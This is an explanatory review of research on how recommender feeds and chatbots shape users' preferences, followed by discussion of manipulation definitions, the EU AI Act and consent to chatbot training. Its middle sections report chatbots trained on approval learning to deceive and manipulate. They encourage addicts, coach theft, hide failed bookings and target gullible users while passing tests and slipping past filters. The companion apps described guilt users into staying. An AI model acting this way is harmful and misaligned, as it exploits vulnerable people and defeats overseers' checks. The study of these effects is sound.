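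X could reasonably treat a new follow as evidence of what a person likes, even though its own feed had helped to produce that follow. Ashton and Franklin describe this problem, and random assignment makes it visible here.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects lasted after people left the ranked feed, and the explanation based on followed accounts makes this plausible. But they inferred it from two different groups. Switching the ranked feed on for some people, then off again, and surveying them months later would have been much better evidence. People who had chosen the chronological feed may be easier to influence in this way than people who had kept the default. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control, could matter.

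The study also doesn't show why X's feed favoured conservative posts. The system may have learned that they got more reactions, or the company may have preferred them. Only the first explanation would be an argument against systems that learn from their users.

Other changes to ranking can affect how people feel about the opposing party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down in people's X feeds. Affective polarisation rose when people saw more of these posts and fell when they saw fewer. The other studies found no such effect, but their results apply to the particular feeds they tested. A feed that learned to favour hostile posts more strongly might increase polarisation.

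### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence that assistants change what their users want comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendlier versions joked, took an interest in the user, and talked about feelings and experiences they claimed to have.

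In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people who used the friendly versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret that the study was ending.

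The friendly versions also made people more interested in seeking AI companionship, again by about 6 points, after adjusting for their initial interest. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random and asked people directly, so the result shows that the chatbot changed what people wanted, and is hard to explain as a change in the options they were offered or a trend among the participants.

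After a month with the friendly versions, people were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings, although most still doubted it.

Participants' mood improved slightly after each conversation, but the friendly versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. Participants also didn't rate the friendly versions as more helpful than the cold ones.

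Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. They found it in 23% of participants, but about a quarter would show it if the changes were random, because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell. The comparison between chatbots is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the friendly chatbot also discussed personal and emotional subjects.

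Moderately friendly versions had the strongest effects, because people found the friendliest one off-putting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become friendlier each year. In friendliness, the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway from the neutral version to the one with the strongest effects.

A company that trains on reactions to single conversations would tend to choose the friendly versions, since they do best on the first day. That supports the view that training for approval is at fault. However, the experiment doesn't show the effects of such training, because the researchers set the friendliness themselves and kept it fixed.

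### Does knowing the user matter?

Critics of hidden influence worry that a system becomes better able to influence a person as it learns about them. Google DeepMind tested part of this idea in September 2026. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report on 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships. For one group, the chatbot read summaries of the earlier conversations. For another, it read a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality. For the third, it had only the current conversation.

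Over the five days, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. They also described their conversations as more intimate. The chatbots that knew about their users had no detectable advantage on any of these measures. At first, people were less willing to take advice from these chatbots, perhaps because the advice felt presumptuous.

Kirk and colleagues also gave some chatbots a memory of earlier conversations, but this mostly had no effect. One reason may be that a friendly chatbot can seem to know its user personally. Even among people whose chatbot had no such memory, the friendly versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

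In the DeepMind trial, the number of personal details people revealed did rise faster with the chatbot that had a memory, although they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. If this result holds up, a chatbot's memory could lead people to reveal more of the information it relies on without noticing.

The most worrying result is that, after five days, participants in two of the three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. The third group, whose chatbot was given their questionnaire answers, did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a form seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. That explanation is a guess, and the result needs to be replicated.

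It also isn't clear how much of the change the chatbots caused. Everyone in the trial used one, so there was no comparison group that thought about relationships for five days without AI. The topic changed each day too, and discussing personal boundaries may well lead to a more intimate conversation than describing an ideal friendship. The trial provides better evidence that these forms of personalisation add little over five days than that using a chatbot for five days changes people.

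### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Unlike these chatbots, the one that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* was meant to change users' minds about a particular subject. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

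| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 in each conversation that mentioned it | 212 |

The 1-point change is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The effect was small mainly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

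The arguments were rare, but Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who heard them moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the assistant the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about budgeting is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

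The comparison favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while people in the covert group might have heard the last argument weeks earlier. Among those who had given the assistant an opening in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was larger, at about 0.1 standard deviations, but less than a third of the open one. We don't know how much of the 21 points would have remained after eight weeks.

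Users did sense that something was wrong. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Yet they sent about as many messages as everyone else, so a company that tracked only usage over those eight weeks would not have noticed their unease.

The experiment tests what happens when a company gives an assistant a hidden aim, not when the assistant picks one up by learning from users. Training on approval might even discourage this kind of persuasion. Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score replies to the same messages, and the subtle replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones.

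An assistant trained on approval is more likely to agree with its users than to argue with them. The comparable danger with such an assistant is that people become surer of what they already think, which this experiment didn't test. Akbulut and colleagues cite other research in which flattering advice made people less willing to be considerate in a conflict, and repeated exposure to it affected how satisfied they were with other people.

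### What an average can hide

Liu and colleagues designed their first three YouTube experiments to detect average changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a political scale from 0 to 1, so they could easily have missed a large change in a small share of users. If one person in 50 moved from the middle of the scale to one end and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.01. More than two billion people log in to YouTube each month, and one in 50 of them would be over 40 million people.

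The experiments don't show that any group of users is especially susceptible. Liu and colleagues looked for larger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found none. But those traits may not identify the people most at risk, and people in crisis are unlikely to sign up for a four-week study. The average effect on healthy volunteers is little help in understanding the few cases where a chatbot may have contributed to a breakdown.

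It is just as hard to extrapolate from weeks to years. If covert persuasion kept adding 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, it would reach about 0.22 in a year, which would be politically important, but it might never matter if it levelled off or faded. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of growth in their weekly surveys. In a side experiment, they had the assistant praise social media to people they had asked to discuss it, and the effect on opinion fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' study, by contrast, attachment grew while enjoyment faded, so whether a month of use looks reassuring or worrying depends on what researchers measure.

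Hardly any of these experiments tested a system while it was learning how to influence people, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. The YouTube menus followed fixed rules, and the chatbots' weights didn't change. The X and Facebook experiments used real feeds, but compared the whole ranked feed with no ranked feed. D'Ignazi and colleagues used a ranking that learned, but recorded only clicks. Researchers have shown systems learning to shift people's preferences mainly in simulations with programmed users.

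The experiments show that a slanted feed doesn't radicalise most people in an evening, and that an assistant can't easily shift national opinion through subtle suggestions. They also show that these systems do more than reflect what people already want. A few weeks of X's feed slightly changed some people's politics, and a month with a friendly chatbot made people want to spend more time with it.

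### A year-long test

A company could get much closer to an answer by studying people who have never used its product, since the X study suggests that the first weeks may matter most. It would randomly assign some to a version that keeps learning from engagement or approval, and others to the same starting version with the learning turned off. A difference between the groups would be due to the learning and not to feeds or chatbots in general. The company could also pay a third group to wait a year before joining.

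Every few months, independent researchers would ask all three groups, outside the app, about their interests, opinions and friendships. After a year, the first two groups would move to the same version, and the researchers would question them again six months later to test whether the effects last.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found, the study would need about 14,000 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers. It should also count the people who change a great deal, and about 4,700 in each group would be enough to tell whether that happens to one person in 100 instead of one in 200. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting their own smaller samples for such time-consuming work, so a study this size would probably need a platform's help.

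One objection is that a company shouldn't assign people to a version it suspects of harming them. But if the company already gives that version to everybody, a study would expose fewer people to it. Researchers would still have to watch for participants in distress and be ready to stop the study.

Researchers would also have to ask people, before and after, which changes they would welcome, because a difference between the groups wouldn't by itself show that anyone was worse off.

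## Can influence that nobody intended be manipulation?

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to prolong conversations. One night a man types goodnight, and the chatbot happens to reply that there is one more thing it wants to tell him. This is false, but he stays ten minutes to find out what it is. Training reinforces replies that precede longer conversations, and within a few months the chatbot answers most goodbyes this way. Nobody at the company wrote the line, asked for it or noticed it.

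If a friend did this to him every night, the man could fairly call it manipulation. But people usually think of manipulation as deliberate, and Susser and colleagues include intent in their definition of it as hidden influence. In this case, no one clearly had that intent. The engineers wanted longer conversations and never thought about goodbyes. The chatbot produced the line, but it may not have aims.

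### What rival definitions imply

The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't. A woman who makes her brother feel guilty about moving abroad, while thinking he has done nothing wrong, is manipulating him. If she believes he is abandoning the family, she isn't manipulating him, even if she uses the same words. The chatbot gave the man a false impression, but nobody was trying to mislead him. On Noggle's account, the company made a bad product but the man wasn't manipulated, unless the chatbot itself counts as trying to mislead him.

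Michael Klenk replaces the intent to mislead with carelessness. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the person a good reason to do it. The company fits this description fairly well, because it wanted people to stay and its training process kept whatever made them stay, whether or not they had a reason to. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the philosopher Marcia Baron similarly thinks a manipulator needs an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it, but needn't be aware of intending to manipulate.

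Carelessness is a broad category, though. A supermarket that plays slow music because customers then buy more isn't showing them reasons to buy either. Someone who accepts Klenk's account has to call the music mildly manipulative or explain what makes it different.

Carroll and colleagues examine four features that earlier definitions of manipulation have used, but don't settle on a definition of their own. The goodnight chatbot has some of these features more clearly than others.

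| Mark | Meaning | The goodnight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour raises the system's reward in training | Yes, because longer conversations score higher |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how the behaviour will serve its objective | Unclear |
| Covertness | The person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | Yes, at least at first |
| Harm | The person ends up worse off | Slight on one night, perhaps serious over a year |

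An incentive to influence users isn't enough to make a system manipulative, because the system may never learn to act on it. A definition of manipulation that ignores intent could include a single bad reply that a system tried at random during training, but requiring intent means somebody has to detect it. Carroll and colleagues describe one proposal, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. But nobody has a reliable way to check what a language model foresees.

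They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Many researchers still use a definition like this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective they can't see. But in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation and often aren't hidden. Someone whose chatbot begs them not to leave knows what the begging is for. They haven't agreed to it, but they can still close the app, so neither "persuaded" nor "coerced" seems right.

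If harm is part of the definition of manipulation, we again have to decide which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a maths program that chooses exercises to change what pupils believe about fractions would count as manipulative.

### Four chatbots trained on simulated approval

The goodnight chatbot is invented, but Williams and colleagues showed that training on approval can produce similar tactics. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and a second AI model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as those users might. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped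 rising.

They did this in four settings:

| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| Users describe a problem, such as gambling or drug use, and want permission to continue | Encourage them |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails where they can't see it | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk them out of the trip |
| Users wonder whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them try it |
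| Users ask about politics and reveal their own views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful tactics appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit said she was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

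In these runs the chatbot could win over every simulated user by harmful means, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom were exploitable. The chatbot read notes about each user, and the notes on exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their bad habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

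The way the researchers selected examples helps explain this. In a round of 160 conversations, the ten with the best ratings become thumbs-up examples. Two per cent of 160 is about three, so if encouraging those three users earns top ratings, their conversations make up nearly a third of the examples the chatbot learns to imitate.

In another run, the notes didn't mention gullibility. They differed only in that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to give bad advice to people who liked red. When both groups began with identical messages, the chatbot had to infer during the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

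### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots standard tests. One checked whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a different one. Another checked whether it praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. A third measured how offensive its sentence completions were. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Nothing in a quiz question indicates that the user is gullible, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

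The researchers also tried two safeguards. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they reduced the harm only slightly. But they did improve the test scores, so a company relying on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. With the booking tool, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead asked people whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies, even though its input showed that the tool had failed and its instructions described hiding the failure as deception. In the therapy setting, the filter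 caught most of the bad advice, but the chatbot still learned to give bad advice from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

### How far the results go

These experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, at least if manipulation doesn't require a human who intends it. They don't measure how often this happens. AI models simulated the users, the booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risky step tended to enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest of those was small by current standards.

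Real feedback has at least one similar fault. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Removing some of the unsafe examples from its training data barely helped.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), is the closest thing to a replication. They trained 11 models of different sizes in three of the four settings, leaving out the booking assistant, and measured how much worse each model treated exploitable users than others. Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice and political settings.

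To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the models that they were therapists was enough to stop larger models from doing worse. Larger models became clearly safer only when the researchers also stated that some users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond more to an explicit warning, but they are also better at detecting when someone is seeking approval and giving it to them.

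Safety training gave some protection. Two models without it exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, despite being much larger. But a model's behaviour before training on approval poorly predicted its behaviour afterwards. One mid-sized model showed no sign of exploiting anybody for the first half of training, then went on to exploit users more than the smallest models did.

The two studies also trained their models differently. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a harmful tactic could spread only if the model already produced it fairly often. Williams and colleagues picked the best conversations from a large pool, so even a rare tactic could spread. A company that searches millions of real conversations for the best-rated replies would be using a method closer to the second.

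Neither study used the most capable models of 2026. Half of the users in the newer one were exploitable, so it didn't test whether a model would single out a tiny minority. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models and found that how often they manipulated varied widely with the scenario and the prompt. Rates were highest only when the instructions openly permitted manipulation. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, but the study measured responses to prompts, so it doesn't show what models learn from approval.

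### Did the chatbot mean to do it?

If the chatbot intended to mislead people, it might be a manipulator even on Noggle's account. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before replying. One simulated user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take it again. In one version of his profile, he depended on the chatbot's guidance, and the chatbot wrote that it should agree with him so that he would keep coming back. In another, he was willing to examine his addiction, and the chatbot wrote a plan to help him stay off the drug.

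The chatbot's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, though it looks like intent. The chatbot hadn't used a scratchpad in training, and it was under strong instructions to explain its motives. It nearly always justified bad advice by claiming it would be good for the user, sometimes misreading the profile to do so.

The experiment with red and blue suggests that the chatbot's behaviour was closer to a habit than a plan. Liking red doesn't make a person easier to fool, and the chatbot had only learned which reply earned approval from people who liked red. One way to tell a habit from a plan, based on an idea Carroll and colleagues discuss, is to change what the behaviour achieves. If exploitable users stopped approving of bad advice and the chatbot could detect this, a system with a plan should stop giving it, while one with a habit would continue until someone retrained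 it.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Apps already on the market behave much like the goodnight chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six of them by saying goodbye to each 200 times. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell and recorded the reply.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
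|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4%, excluding Flourish, a wellness app. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

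De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these replies work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Would stop using the app (0–100) |
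|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The "one more thing" reply kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit the app any more. They stayed out of curiosity rather than greater enjoyment. A company that trained its AI to increase both conversation length and return visits would probably end up with this tactic and drop begging, which puts people off.

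The extra time should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have been in a hurry, and participants spent part of the 98 seconds asking what the chatbot wanted to say. But three-quarters of those who kept talking after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to go.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the apps came to behave this way. Someone may have designed them to. The companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a motive, and a companion app can do without such replies, as Flourish does. But a motive doesn't prove that anybody instructed the apps to try to keep users from leaving.

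The apps may also have learned it from users. Williams and colleagues identify Replika and Chai as two of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five, which weakens this explanation. The effect of learning also depends on the training signal. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot say goodbye more often, while training on conversation length would tend to make a chatbot say it less often.

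A third possibility is that the models are imitating fiction. Language models learn from novels and other writing full of possessive lovers, and a reply in which a character grabs someone's arm reads like fiction. The researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and some of those characters are probably meant to be clingy. An app that promotes the characters people talk to most could also favour clingy ones, even if no model was trained to be clingy.

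The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, but the companies could. They could read the instructions they give each character, then send the same goodbyes to versions of the model from before and after training on feedback. If only the later version pressed users to stay, the behaviour was learned from that training.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide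 turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "purposefully" makes intent relevant, even though the words "or the effect" seem to cover systems that distort behaviour without anyone wanting them to. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman read "purposefully" as requiring the system to act on some kind of plan, which would exclude systems that manipulate people only incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could instead infer intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, or effects the company could have foreseen, much as they do in negligence cases.

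The Act's preamble says that a company needn't have intended significant harm for the ban to apply. The European Commission's guidelines, published the month the ban took effect, add that it can also apply when a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, without its maker intending it. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

The harm threshold is likely to exclude more cases. A chatbot that encourages someone to go back to methamphetamine would probably meet it, but one that delays a goodbye by a minute and a half wouldn't, unless the minutes added up to serious harm. The preamble allows for harms that accumulate, but it focuses on important effects on health or finances. While the Act was still a draft, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposed that legislators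 also count harm to people's time and autonomy. Article 5 doesn't list either, so someone who loses an hour every night may have to show that it damaged their health.

A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it doesn't contain the word "purposefully". It would help a child or someone deep in debt, but it is less clear that it would help an adult whose only weakness is being easily led, the kind of person the chatbot in the 2% experiment learned to target. The OECD article called for the law to protect people whose psychological traits a system had measured and exploited.

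### Finding out and carrying on

Suppose an employee finally reads some of the goodnight conversations and reports them, and the company decides to change nothing.

A greengrocer whose scale reads 5% too high overcharges customers by mistake. If he discovers the fault and keeps using the scale because it makes him money, he is cheating them, although he didn't break it and does nothing differently. The same seems true of the company.

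Someone can know that an action will have an effect without intending it. A dentist knows that an injection will hurt but doesn't aim to cause pain. So it matters why the company keeps the chatbot. If it does so because the line works, it is relying on people's false belief, and even Noggle's account should apply. If it does so because the only alternative is much worse at recognising users in crisis, it is tolerating the deception for the sake of those users. That may still be wrong, but the charge of manipulation is weaker. On Klenk's account the company's motive matters less, because it was already careless when it chose to train on conversation length, and the report only makes that carelessness harder to excuse.

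If knowledge creates intent, this could encourage companies not to look, and their lawyers may think it safest that nobody reads the conversations. Carroll and colleagues mention that executives may refuse to fund research whose results could threaten profits. A rule based on what a company could have foreseen removes most of the advantage of not looking. Companies that train chatbots on users' approval have had published evidence of what may happen since 2024, and makers of companion apps have had a list of six tactics to check for since 2025.

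### What depends on the word

The man who stays up late loses the same amount of sleep whether or not anyone manipulated him. People who favour product safety rules, or who blame the training objective, can make their case without calling the influence manipulation.

Whether influence counts as manipulation matters more when the harm is small or hard to prove. On the hidden-influence view, a user whom a chatbot manipulated has a complaint even if he lost no sleep. The classification also affects which law applies, because Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices, while the Digital Services Act requires only reasonable measures against a risk.

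The definition of manipulation also affects what testers should measure. In experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change as a result. If manipulation is a matter of method, a model that constantly tries to make people feel guilty is manipulative even if nobody gives in, but it might not be if manipulation requires harm.

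For systems that learn, Klenk's account seems the most useful, since training on engagement or approval keeps whatever tactic works. It is fair to call the goodnight line manipulative once training has made it a habit, even if nobody at the company knows about it. Calling the company a manipulator is a more serious charge, and should depend on what it knew or could easily have found out, for example by having an employee spend an afternoon reading a few hundred replies to people who are trying to leave.

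## Can people give informed consent to a system that keeps changing?

When the man with the goodnight chatbot signed up, he probably ticked a box that let the company use his conversations to improve its service. If he complained, the company could cite that consent. He could fairly reply that he never agreed to be lied to at bedtime, and nobody could have warned him about the lies because the chatbot hadn't learned to tell them yet.

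Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, in a summary by the IEEE Computer Society, gives the example of borrowing a car, which is theft if the owner hasn't agreed. The agreement has to be about "a clearly defined action", so someone who lends a car for an afternoon hasn't agreed to let the borrower sell it.

For consent to be valid, the company has to disclose what it plans to do, and the user has to understand it. The user must also agree to something reasonably specific, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw later.

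### Four separate agreements

One tick at sign-up may stand for four different agreements:

| What the user agrees to | Example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The company stores a chat about a divorce | Delete the chat, though some copies may remain |
| Training | The chat helps to adjust the next model | Turn off training, usually for future models only |
| Being experimented on | The user gets an unreleased version at random | Usually only by leaving |
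| Being influenced | The new version makes the user keener on the divorce | Only by leaving, and the effect may last |

People can reasonably accept some parts of a system that learns from its users and refuse others. Someone may want the company to keep old chats to reread, but not want a model to learn from them. Privacy settings mostly cover storage and training. A user who turns off training still talks to a model that learned from the users who left it on.

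### Where consent falls short

Disclosure is already poor for data collection and training. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of six American chatbot developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. The policies spanned 28 documents, at least six of them from OpenAI, and important practices often appeared only on a subsidiary page. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about changes to these other pages.

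Clearer consent notices would solve only part of the problem. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that a company can't tell people in advance how their data will be used when its value lies in uses nobody has thought of yet. A company also can't tell them in advance what a model will learn from their data. For example, OpenAI couldn't have told users in March 2025 that their ratings would help make ChatGPT sycophantic in April.

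People can consent to uncertainty. A patient who joins a drug trial agrees to take a drug whose side effects nobody fully knows, but the doctors can still describe the procedure, the known risks and what would make them stop the trial. Similarly, a company could tell users which signals it trains on, what it is trying to increase and what it will never try to change. Users would then be consenting to a process with limits, which can stay the same while the model changes.

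Specific consent is harder to get with the wording companies use now. Amazon's chatbot, for example, displayed a notice that it might use people's interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models", which would cover almost any change to the system.

Whether users are free to refuse depends on what they would lose by refusing. Fortune (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025, Meta would use people's conversations with its chatbot to choose their adverts and recommendations, and that they could avoid this only by not using the chatbot. Most people can manage without Meta AI. Leaving Instagram is a bigger loss, as shown by the students who wanted $47 to give it up for a month.

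### What the main chatbots do

This summary of consumer accounts is based on the companies' own pages and King and colleagues' analysis. Entries marked 2025 come from older policies and may have changed.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes, for adults | Yes |
| How to refuse | Training setting, for new chats | Training setting, for new and stored chats | Turn off Keep Activity, for future chats | No clear route (2025); objection form in the EU |
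| How long it keeps chats | Some indefinitely (2025) | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it | As long as Meta needs them (2025) |
| Under-18s | Allowed from 13, with no stated exception from training (2025) | Not allowed | Training only if they turn it on (2025) | Allowed from 13, with no stated exception for chats (2025) |

The settings have exceptions. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that chats its human reviewers have seen stay on file for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. If someone turns off Keep Activity and then sends feedback, Google may use the feedback along with the previous 24 hours of chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company keeps chats for up to two years if its safety systems flag them as breaking its rules, and keeps feedback for five years.

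Children generally can't give legal consent to training. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six developers appeared to train on children's chats, though Google did so only if the child opted in. Microsoft said it excluded signed-in users under 18. Anthropic bans under-18s but didn't check ages when people created accounts.

Business customers get better terms. OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless they opt in, and King and colleagues found this to be typical. Companies can evidently ask permission first when the customer has enough bargaining power.

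Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic, too, could train on consumers' chats only if the user had opted in or reported the material, or if the company had flagged it for safety review. In August 2025 the company switched to training on chats unless users turn this off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to such policies. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and after that couldn't use Claude until they did, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

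Telling users about the new terms was better than changing them silently, and anyone could say no and keep using Claude. The new terms didn't apply to old chats unless the user resumed one. But someone who resumed a chat from the spring brought it under rules that hadn't existed when they started it.

Google and OpenAI both warn people not to enter anything sensitive that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is hard to follow for someone asking about an illness or a marriage. Users also can't foresee every risk. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 users' images online, all from people who hadn't opted out of training (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

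### Europe doesn't require consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies process personal data on several legal grounds, of which consent is only one. For training, developers usually rely on another, called *legitimate interest*. King and colleagues found that every company in their sample that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interest for training. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory and for training on voice recordings, but on legitimate interest for using chats to improve its models.

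The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) sets out three conditions for a company that relies on legitimate interest. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The draft guidelines cover data scraped from websites, but the conditions come from the GDPR and so apply to chats too. People can also object, and Meta promises in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) to honour every objection form it receives.

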